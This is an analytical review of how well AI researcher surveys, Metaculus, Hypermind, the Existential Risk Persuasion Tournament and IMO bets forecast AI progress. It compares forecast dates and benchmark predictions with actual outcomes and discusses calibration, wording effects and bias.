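Researchers' forecasts differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. But HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which implies that they can do every job better and more cheaply too, so full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date.

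The choice between fixed probabilities and fixed years also matters. The raw 2023 answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show both effects.

| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Some researchers were asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a given chance of arriving, and others to give the probability that it would arrive within a given number of years. The organisers assigned the wording at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. But the typical answer for HLMI within 20 years was in effect 50% among those who named years and 30% among those who gave probabilities. After curve fitting, those who named years gave a 50% chance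 of HLMI within 17 years, and those who gave probabilities gave the same chance within 34 years. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

They also cannot explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question on full automation came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made respondents think harder about the obstacles. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to go largely unused for generations.

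There is some evidence that the HLMI date better reflects what researchers believe. Respondents also estimated how far AI had progressed towards human level in their own area since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years until human-level performance, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. But each estimate covers only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer.

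Adamczewski's preferred analysis combines the two milestones and uses the median of the individual forecasts instead of their average. The table compares it with the published method. Adamczewski also recalculated the date for full automation using the published method and got 2110, compared with 2116 in the published results.

| 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
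| HLMI, average of forecasts | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, average of forecasts | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of forecasts | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski argues that combining the two is fairer because the HLMI date has received far more publicity, and reporting it alone makes researchers seem to expect human-level AI sooner than their full set of answers implies. That is a good reason to report both, but 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory answers, and averaging them does not show which is closer to the truth. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median improves on the average.

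The spread of opinion is more informative than any of these dates. A quarter of respondents gave full automation of tasks or jobs less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%, so at most one of these groups can be close to right.

### How far the dates moved between waves

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
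|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | not compared here | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved by only one year, even though large language models had appeared. The date for full automation moved 28 years further into the future. Then, in little more than a year, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date 48 years earlier. The addition of more conferences to the survey pool probably doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the new conferences gave similar answers to the rest. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the most likely cause.

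A 13-year shift in one year suggests that researchers in 2022 underrated what was already possible, since ChatGPT grew out of language models that many of them would have known about. The 2023 shift is smaller than the 17-year difference between the two ways of asking about HLMI in that year's survey, so comparisons between waves make sense only when the questions are the same.

The shift was much larger for distant milestones than for particular tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year. Forecasts of distant milestones change more easily because there is little evidence to base them on.

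### The milestones checked

The individual tasks are the best test of the survey's accuracy, because many of their dates have passed. The organisers kept every 2016 task in the later surveys, whether or not they thought AI could already do it, and did not judge which forecasts had come true. The table uses the median dates in the 2016 survey's paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, each based on the answers of a few dozen people. It compares each date with that of the first strong public demonstration, and counts a forecast as on time if the two are within two years of each other.

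| Task | 2016 forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | People still beat the programs in the annual contest | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | On time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots could fold laundry by 2024, but more slowly | Late |
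| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar reached the top rank in 2019, without using video | Late, disputed |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 | On time |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | GPT-4 could do this for widely used languages in 2023 | On time |
| Write simple Python programs from a description | 2024 | OpenAI released Codex in 2021 | Early |
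| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | No general-purpose robot had done this by then | Late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 standard games in 2020 | Early |
| Write a history essay that earns high school marks | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by 2023 | Early |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 2027 | Convincing imitations appeared in 2023 and 2024 | Early, disputed |
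| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 | Early |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | AI solved many open research problems in 2026 | Early, disputed |

Six of the 13 tasks came early, three on time and four late. StarCraft is counted as late, though a grader who accepted DeepMind's AlphaStar would count it as early. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it read the game's data directly and did not show that it could beat the very best players half the time.

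The song milestone is disputed because a person wrote the best-known imitation, a 2023 track in the style of the rapper Drake and the singer The Weeknd, and used software only to copy their voices. Programs that generate a whole song from a text description followed within a year, but whether they would fool experienced listeners depends on the artist and the song.

The theorem question required AI to think up the theorems as well as prove them. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. People had posed those problems, so a strict grader could wait for stronger evidence before counting the milestone as met. Even so, the 2059 forecast now looks decades too late.

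Counting all 13 tasks exaggerates how cautious the researchers were, because of the early-closing bias. The last three tasks have forecast dates after 2026, so they could only appear in the table by being achieved early. Other tasks with late dates are still open. One is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as a person plays in a lifetime, which the 2016 survey forecast for 2034. AlphaGo, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol shortly before that survey, had trained on vastly more games.

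Of the ten tasks whose dates have arrived, AI did six by the forecast year. That is a good result, since about half should have happened by then if the median dates were well calibrated, but the sample is small. About a dozen other tasks in the 2016 survey had dates up to 2026 but are harder to grade. Many concern language, such as answering factual questions using the web, and chatbots could probably do most of those by the forecast date. Including them would make the researchers look more cautious.

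The researchers did much worse at predicting the order of events. They expected robots to fold laundry about 28 years before AI could match the best Putnam entrants, but AI reached the Putnam standard first. Most of the milestones that came early were in code, writing and mathematics, and two of the four late ones required a robot. A forecast with the right overall pace but the wrong order would still mislead a government deciding which jobs AI would affect first.

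The errors also varied widely in size. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late, while the forecasts for the late tasks in the table were off by a few years, or by an amount that is still growing. Later surveys corrected some of these errors. By 2023, the forecast for the Putnam contest was no later than 2033, and the forecast for a New York Times bestseller had moved from 2049 to before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

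Forecasts for research mathematics changed much less. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and solve long-standing open problems in 27 years, in about 2050. In the December 2024 survey, the forecast for solving open problems was about 2054, but according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

The 2023 survey's forecasts for short-term software tasks were also somewhat cautious. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same chance that it could download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents could do both by about 2025.

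### What counts in the survey's favour

Some forecasts are hard to grade because the organisers count a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The forecast for Angry Birds may have been wrong only because no leading laboratory cared enough to try, and the same may be true of StarCraft, which DeepMind stopped working on after AlphaStar. These tasks are therefore poor evidence that researchers were too optimistic.

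But the definition also means that milestones reached ahead of forecast were reached even earlier. If OpenAI released a model that could write good school essays in late 2022, a leading laboratory could probably have built one in 2021. The researchers were therefore more cautious than the table suggests.

Some forecasts moved later as progress disappointed. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 tasks had later forecast dates by 2022 and 2023 than in the 2016 survey. Forecasts for three of the four occupations in the survey (surgeon, retail salesperson and truck driver) also moved later, while the forecast for AI researcher moved earlier. At first sight, this suggests that researchers in 2016 had been too optimistic about most tasks.

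Part of the shift towards later dates comes from the method. The fitted curves start on the survey date, so the combined forecast cannot put a task in the past. A task that the 2016 survey forecast for 2019 had to get a later date in the 2022 survey, even if AI had already done it by 2019. Respondents may also have read a task more strictly once AI could do an easy version of it. The shift is therefore better evidence for surgery and truck driving, which AI had clearly not taken over, than for transcription or translation.

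The respondents also had little reason to forecast carefully. Unlike tournament participants, they were not chosen for past accuracy, and their $50 payment did not depend on being right. Most spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey and will never receive a score for their forecasts. The organisers describe them as experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Grace defends the survey mainly as a record of what researchers believe, which matters to people deciding how seriously to take AI. In the FAQ, Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and says respondents disagree so widely that the average respondent must be fairly inaccurate, although their combined judgement could still be good. For ordinary tasks with dates up to 2026, the combined judgement was roughly calibrated. But the HLMI forecast depends on the last and hardest tasks, where the survey has almost no settled answers and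 changing the wording can double the expected wait.

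## Public forecasting platforms on AI benchmarks, 2018 to 2023

Unlike the AI researchers in the surveys, forecasters on Metaculus can revise their answers until a question closes, and the site publishes how accurate they were. By 2023, Metaculus had resolved enough AI questions for several people to assess the forecasters' record, and they reached quite different conclusions.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

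The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, which asks people for probabilities instead of having them trade. On a question about a number or a date, each forecaster shapes a probability curve over a range and can blend several curves, such as one for steady progress and one for a sudden jump.

Metaculus combines these answers in two ways. The Community Prediction is the median forecast, with recent forecasts counting for more. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and then moves the result away from 50%, because combined forecasts are often too close to it. A simple way to make this adjustment is to convert the probability to odds and raise the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 70% (odds of 2.33 to 1) becomes 78%. Metaculus uses a more elaborate model, which it has refined since 2017.

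*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, compares several ways of combining the site's forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction had the best average score in most comparisons, though its lead may shrink when many people answer a question.

### Three reviews of the AI record

Dillon's 2021 review covered 64 resolved AI questions, of which 41 were yes-or-no, 16 asked for a number and seven asked for a date. Dillon scored the community forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. On the yes-or-no questions, the crowd expected about 17 developments to happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been 2.5%. But AI developments tend to arrive together, so Dillon took this as only weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress.

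The numerical forecasts were too confident. Only two of the 16 results fell in the middle half of their forecast distributions, where about eight should have. If the questions were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. Eight results showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower.

In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reported that the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.237 in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, against 0.126 on all questions. Grilo described the AI score as close to random, since always predicting 50% earns 0.25. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 in the same category, so the criticism applied only to the unweighted crowd forecast.

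Metaculus replied in May with a larger sample pooled from four AI categories. It weighted forecasts by how long they stood, so a forecast that stood for two months counted twice as much as one that stood for one month.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 number and date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
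| 50%, or probability spread evenly | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus argued that a Brier score of 0.207 is far from chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than that, on average, on questions whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. When Metaculus simulated the 64 questions as if the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration, but weaker evidence of skill, because a crowd can be well calibrated just by staying near 50%.

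Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, tested a baseline that forecast each question from the share of earlier questions in the same categories that had resolved "yes". On AI questions, this baseline had a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better), about the same as always forecasting 50%. The Community Prediction scored 0.210, equivalent to giving 54% to every event that happened and 46% to every event that did not. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.160, equivalent to giving 60% and 40%.

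On numbers and dates, the crowd's CRPS was 44% lower than an evenly spread forecast's, compared with a 17% improvement on yes-or-no questions. But an even spread is easy to beat, because anyone who knows the current value of a benchmark or a price can rule out much of the range. The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the plain median on these number and date questions. Peter Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the reply, explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical AI questions, and that moving its forecasts towards the extremes had made this worse.

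### Scores by lead time

All these averages mix early forecasts with late ones, which are easy. In a comment under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, Grilo gave Brier scores at several lead times.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community Prediction, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
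| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

The crowd's AI forecasts made six months or more ahead were about as accurate as always answering 50%. The Metaculus Prediction was much more accurate, and its score improved as the lead time grew, though that improvement is probably an artefact. The lower rows include only long-running questions, which resolved "yes" less often across the site, and this makes a low (better) score easier to get. The last row has only 13 questions, so two or three unusual results could also change the trend.

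The weighting may have helped so much because AI questions attract enthusiasts who overestimate the chance of dramatic developments. That would fit Dillon's finding that the crowd expected too many such developments, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Very few forecasts made several years ahead could be scored. By early 2023, Metaculus had only eight yes-or-no questions, across all subjects, on which a forecast made five years earlier could be scored. The Community Prediction scored 0.278 on them, worse than always forecasting 50%. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

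### The AI Progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money. The 111 questions covered records on AI benchmarks, the power and price of computer hardware, the number of new research papers posted online, and economic measures such as technology share prices. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded the forecasts on the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The review used the Metaculus Prediction from when each question closed, four months to two years before it resolved.

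Prieto used a log score on which higher is better and an even spread of probability earns zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved number and date questions, and about 30% of the tournament forecasts scored below zero. Prieto suggests that the tournament questions may have been harder than usual or attracted fewer or less careful forecasters. In an earlier round, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766, but on only 11 such questions.

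A few questions strongly affected the tournament's average. Forecasters expected the best graphics chip to deliver about 69 points of performance per dollar in January 2022. It delivered 23, because supply problems and cryptocurrency mining had pushed up prices. Without that question and a similar one for June 2021, the average would have been 0.93.

Four benchmark questions had the opposite effect. Forecasters had concentrated their probability very close to the answer on these questions, which accounted for about half of the tournament's total score. The other 28 benchmark forecasts had an average score of just 0.04, hardly better than spreading the probability evenly.

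The next table compares the results in Prieto's data with the median forecasts. One benchmark result matched its median exactly.

| Subject | Questions | More progress or growth than forecast | Less than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark records | 32 | 20 | 11 |
| Computer hardware | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Number of papers | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Economic measures | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Together, the 69 forecasts showed no statistically significant bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmarks and overestimated hardware and papers. They also overestimated the economic measures, but so slightly that the error could easily be chance.

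One reading is that AI improved surprisingly fast on tests while its effects on the world lagged behind. Prieto is wary of this reading because some of the other measures have little to do with AI progress. The hardware questions, for example, included the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after.

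### Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Two tested language models. MATH uses problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU uses multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The other two tested whether a program could recognise actions in videos, and whether it could still identify images altered to fool it. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

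| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges were accurate and the four questions were independent, two or more results would fall outside them about 5% of the time.

The MATH result depended on when the deadline fell. The best score had been about 7% until Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had also predicted 52% for June 2025, and AI nearly reached that level three years early. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly optimistic. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, Steinhardt (2022) told a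 workshop at a machine learning conference that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted.

Some of the error could have come from the contest's design. Its prize money came to about $20 per question for each participant, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. To test these explanations, Steinhardt looked at forecasts made under other conditions. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, received about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no limit on its width. They put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026, so a result that high in 2022 would have surprised them too. Eli Lifland, another experienced forecaster, thought the MATH result would probably have been above the 95th percentile of his forecast even if the software had allowed any shape.

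In July 2022 Steinhardt made personal forecasts for the following year, and Metaculus users forecast the same questions. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions. *AI forecasting two years in* rates the Metaculus forecast as slightly better than Steinhardt's. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where the result was again far outside their range. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two published techniques would already give 74.2%.

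Steinhardt forecast progress on the MATH benchmark by listing possible improvements, such as training on more mathematical text, and estimating how many points each might add. He found it easy to imagine gains totalling 14 points, and the actual gain was about 18. His list included most of the causes but missed that bigger models usually also train on more data.

One participant in the Hypermind contest wrote that they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public, and so had not forecast on the 2023 MMLU question. Forecasts of AI benchmarks are partly forecasts of what companies have built but not yet announced.

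The 2021 forecast for MATH in 2025 was far too low. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by 1 January 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. The community forecast of 95% listed on the site is from the day the question closed and resolved.

### Why benchmark forecasts were too low

Many of the tournament's benchmark forecasts stayed close to the current record. For a test of object detection, forecasters put the middle half of their probability between 57.3 and 57.6 for June 2021, in effect expecting no change. A new paper raised the record to 58.7 about a month after the question closed. Because a record can't fall, a forecast of almost no change can be far off only by being too low.

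Forecasters assumed that the number of papers would keep growing exponentially, but growth slowed. Their middle 50% range for reinforcement learning papers in 2021 was about 3,800 to 4,200, and the actual number was 3,375. In other forecasts, they had assumed no change, but progress continued.

Progress on new benchmarks is especially easy to underestimate, because few people have tried them. A reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed out that the early MATH scores came from only a couple of models, without techniques that later helped a great deal. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That case was already a reason in 2021 to forecast a much wider range for MATH.

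The direction of forecasters' errors depended partly on whether laboratories were still working on a benchmark, and forecasters were far too optimistic about those that researchers had abandoned. The qualifying record for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge stayed at 43,791 points, while the median forecast for February 2023 was nearly 1.5 million. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the record of 90.94% in June 2021 was higher than forecast, but nobody had beaten it by 2023, so it fell short of the next two forecasts.

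### Bias or bad luck

The tournament's evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark results is weaker than its number of questions implies, because many of them covered the same benchmark on different dates. On average, the results fell at the 63rd percentile of the forecast distributions, compared with the 50th expected from unbiased forecasts. If the 32 questions were independent, that gap would be about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 1% of the time. But the questions covered just 13 measures. Counting each measure once reduces the gap to about 1.5 standard errors, which chance would produce about one time in seven.

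Steinhardt's contest adds a much larger miss, but its two big errors in 2022 also shared a cause, rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than two. They are still strong evidence that forecasters in 2021 misjudged language models, because Samotsvety, Lifland and Steinhardt were surprised too. These forecasters could read each other's reasoning, though. The next year's Metaculus forecasts were also well calibrated on both tests, and a fixed bias should have lasted longer.

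The evidence for overconfidence is more consistent. It appears in Dillon's numerical questions, where the misses went in both directions, and in the Hypermind forecasts. In the tournament, 22 of the 69 results fell below the 10th percentile of the forecast distribution or above the 90th, compared with about 14 expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Steinhardt also thought most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% range needs to be.

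## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts

The crowds on Metaculus and Hypermind mixed AI specialists with hobbyists, so their scores can't show whether subject knowledge matters more than forecasting skill. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics to separate groups of superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. Some questions were due to resolve within two years and others not until 2100.

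### Who took part and how the stages worked

The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, another post written with the institute, reverses the two numbers. Williams's count must be right, because a table in a companion post by Hadshar shows 88 superforecasters answering a question about AI.

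The institute recruited superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of Tetlock's earlier tournament project. It found experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that study existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The experts were therefore not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage of the full results quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Effective altruism is a movement whose members have long worried about AI. Each subject also had few experts. Fourteen people counted as experts on biological risk, eight of them graduate students, and about 30 AI experts answered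 the main AI questions.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions and the institute counts 172, probably because many questions asked about several years. The paper also describes how participants moved from working alone to working in groups over four stages.

1. Each participant forecast alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
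3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Teams read the arguments of another team before giving their final forecasts.

Each team also wrote a shared summary with the best argument for its median forecast and the arguments for higher and lower ones.

The institute rewarded accuracy in two ways. For dates up to 2030, it could wait and compare forecasts with what happened. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the answers of the other superforecasters and experts, and earn more the closer they get. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance but expects the experts' median to be 3% does best by predicting 3% for the experts. Their own 10% forecast doesn't affect their reward. Participants could also win prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more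 accurate.

### Too little AI progress, too much green technology

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, four of them about AI. Three covered benchmarks, including QuALITY, which tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text. The fourth was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

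| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The benchmark figures are presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the real one, since any exact score would have a tiny probability. If so, the experts did quite well on benchmarks. The QuALITY result fell near the middle of their distribution. They gave scores as high as the MATH and MMLU results a probability of about a fifth to a quarter, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see results that high about that often. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the top tenth of the superforecasters' distribution.

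Better language models drove the outcomes of all four questions, so together the outcomes may be only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', the same range as for any one question alone. If the questions were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65.

The superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH partly because many of them had evidently missed Minerva's new record of 50.3%. In their first forecasts, made around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. Discussion, in which one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", helped them raise their final forecasts substantially, though these were still too low.

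In August 2023, before the questions had resolved, Steinhardt compared the final forecasts with the newer Metaculus forecast. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the 2024 result on MATH would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. Those chances should be 5% if the 95th percentile is well calibrated. The experts' forecasts looked better, with chances of 15% and 30% that the results would exceed their 95th percentile, even though their ranges were narrower. Steinhardt's earlier impression was that experts underrated AI even more than other forecasters did. He attributed the reversal partly to selection, since experts who sign up to forecast may be more likely to be right, and partly to effort, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations.

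On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

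Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it. If so, the experts' lead on the AI questions is partly due to AI happening to speed up. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but they are a reason not to treat the AI results as proof that domain knowledge improves forecasts.

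### Other forecasts of the olympiad medal

The olympiad question is useful because several other people forecast nearly the same event. In the contest, the world's best school students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems with full proofs. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei's announcement on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access.

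The best-known early forecasts of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) came from an argument between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, about how smoothly AI would progress. In November 2021 they looked for events they disagreed about. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022–2025 olympiads would win gold there. Yudkowsky's figure was "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as 16%.

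Christiano proposed scoring the two forecasts in bits, using a base-2 log score. A medal would give Yudkowsky one bit, because his 16% forecast was twice Christiano's 8%. No medal would give Christiano about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. A reader objected that doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky over a single medal would be far too much, and Christiano largely agreed, since neither of them had studied the question closely.

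| Forecast | Made | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.955 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.846 |
| Domain experts in the tournament | October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.706 |
| Manifold, on the bet itself | Just before the 2025 contest | 45% | 0.303 |
| Manifold, on the 2025 contest | Before the 2025 contest | 52% | 0.230 |

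The superforecasters gave the lowest figure even though they had eight months more information than Christiano and Yudkowsky, including Minerva. The market prices come from shortly before the event, so their better scores don't show greater skill.

Christiano looked back on his forecast in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on Manifold about the bet. At first he had thought gold was out of reach by 2025. Within a week he raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs, without any news about AI. He blamed a tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, as he had been at the olympiad in 2008. He thought this bias and a wish to seem consistent had kept his final figure down. But he thought the larger factor was public progress in mathematics, which was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

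He had also thought the medal might come from an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, getting lucky in a year with suitable geometry and algebra problems. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, which need a fresh idea each time. Language models won gold in 2025 without solving any. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* rates five of that year's problems as easy to medium, and the sixth, which the models failed, as one of the three hardest since 2000. Christiano had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which it didn't do in 2025.

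By July 2025, winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad no longer required a large advance in AI. Epoch AI argues that AI systems could already solve problems of this difficulty and that the medal mainly showed better reliability. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier. But the evidence from the spring was mixed. Leading language models scored under 5% on the 2025 US olympiad, which also requires proofs, and a few weeks later a new Google model scored about 25%. Traders commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* disagreed about what these results meant, and prices near 50% seem reasonable given what people knew.

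Those prices were noisy, though. When only the 2025 contest was left, the two Manifold markets covered almost the same event, but their prices differed by seven points. Differences in the rules or in the dates of the prices may explain part of that gap. One trader noticed that real-money markets gave about 30% when Manifold gave 70%, and another replied that the real-money question probably required an open-source AI. In 2022, soon after the market on the bet opened, one trader pushed its price from 58% to 40% and complained that the money would be stuck for years. Even 40% would have been more accurate than every named forecaster in the table, but a price that one person can move by 18 points is weak evidence of what a crowd believed.

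Wording mattered most on Metaculus. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires an open-source system, and its median date just before the International Math Olympiad was June 2026. A related question, on when a publicly available language model would reach gold, had a median of January 2026. Both dates are listed beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). Neither forecast had clearly missed when OpenAI's model won gold, because that model was neither open-source nor public, although the dates look six to eleven months too late. The open-source question stayed open after the medal, with a median of August 2026. In 2021, Yudkowsky had objected that a similar open-source rule could make a forecast count as wrong when the technology already existed, so he gave his probability for the technical capability alone.

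A user of the forum LessWrong made a public bet on an early medal in the post *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. One sceptical commenter gave a 30–35% chance that a system never trained on past contest problems would win by 2026, and even that was far above the tournament's figures.

### A tie overall, and a loss to simple rules

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The institute reports that the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, where a standard deviation measures the usual spread in accuracy between participants. Chance could easily produce this gap, which is the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles if accuracy follows a bell curve.

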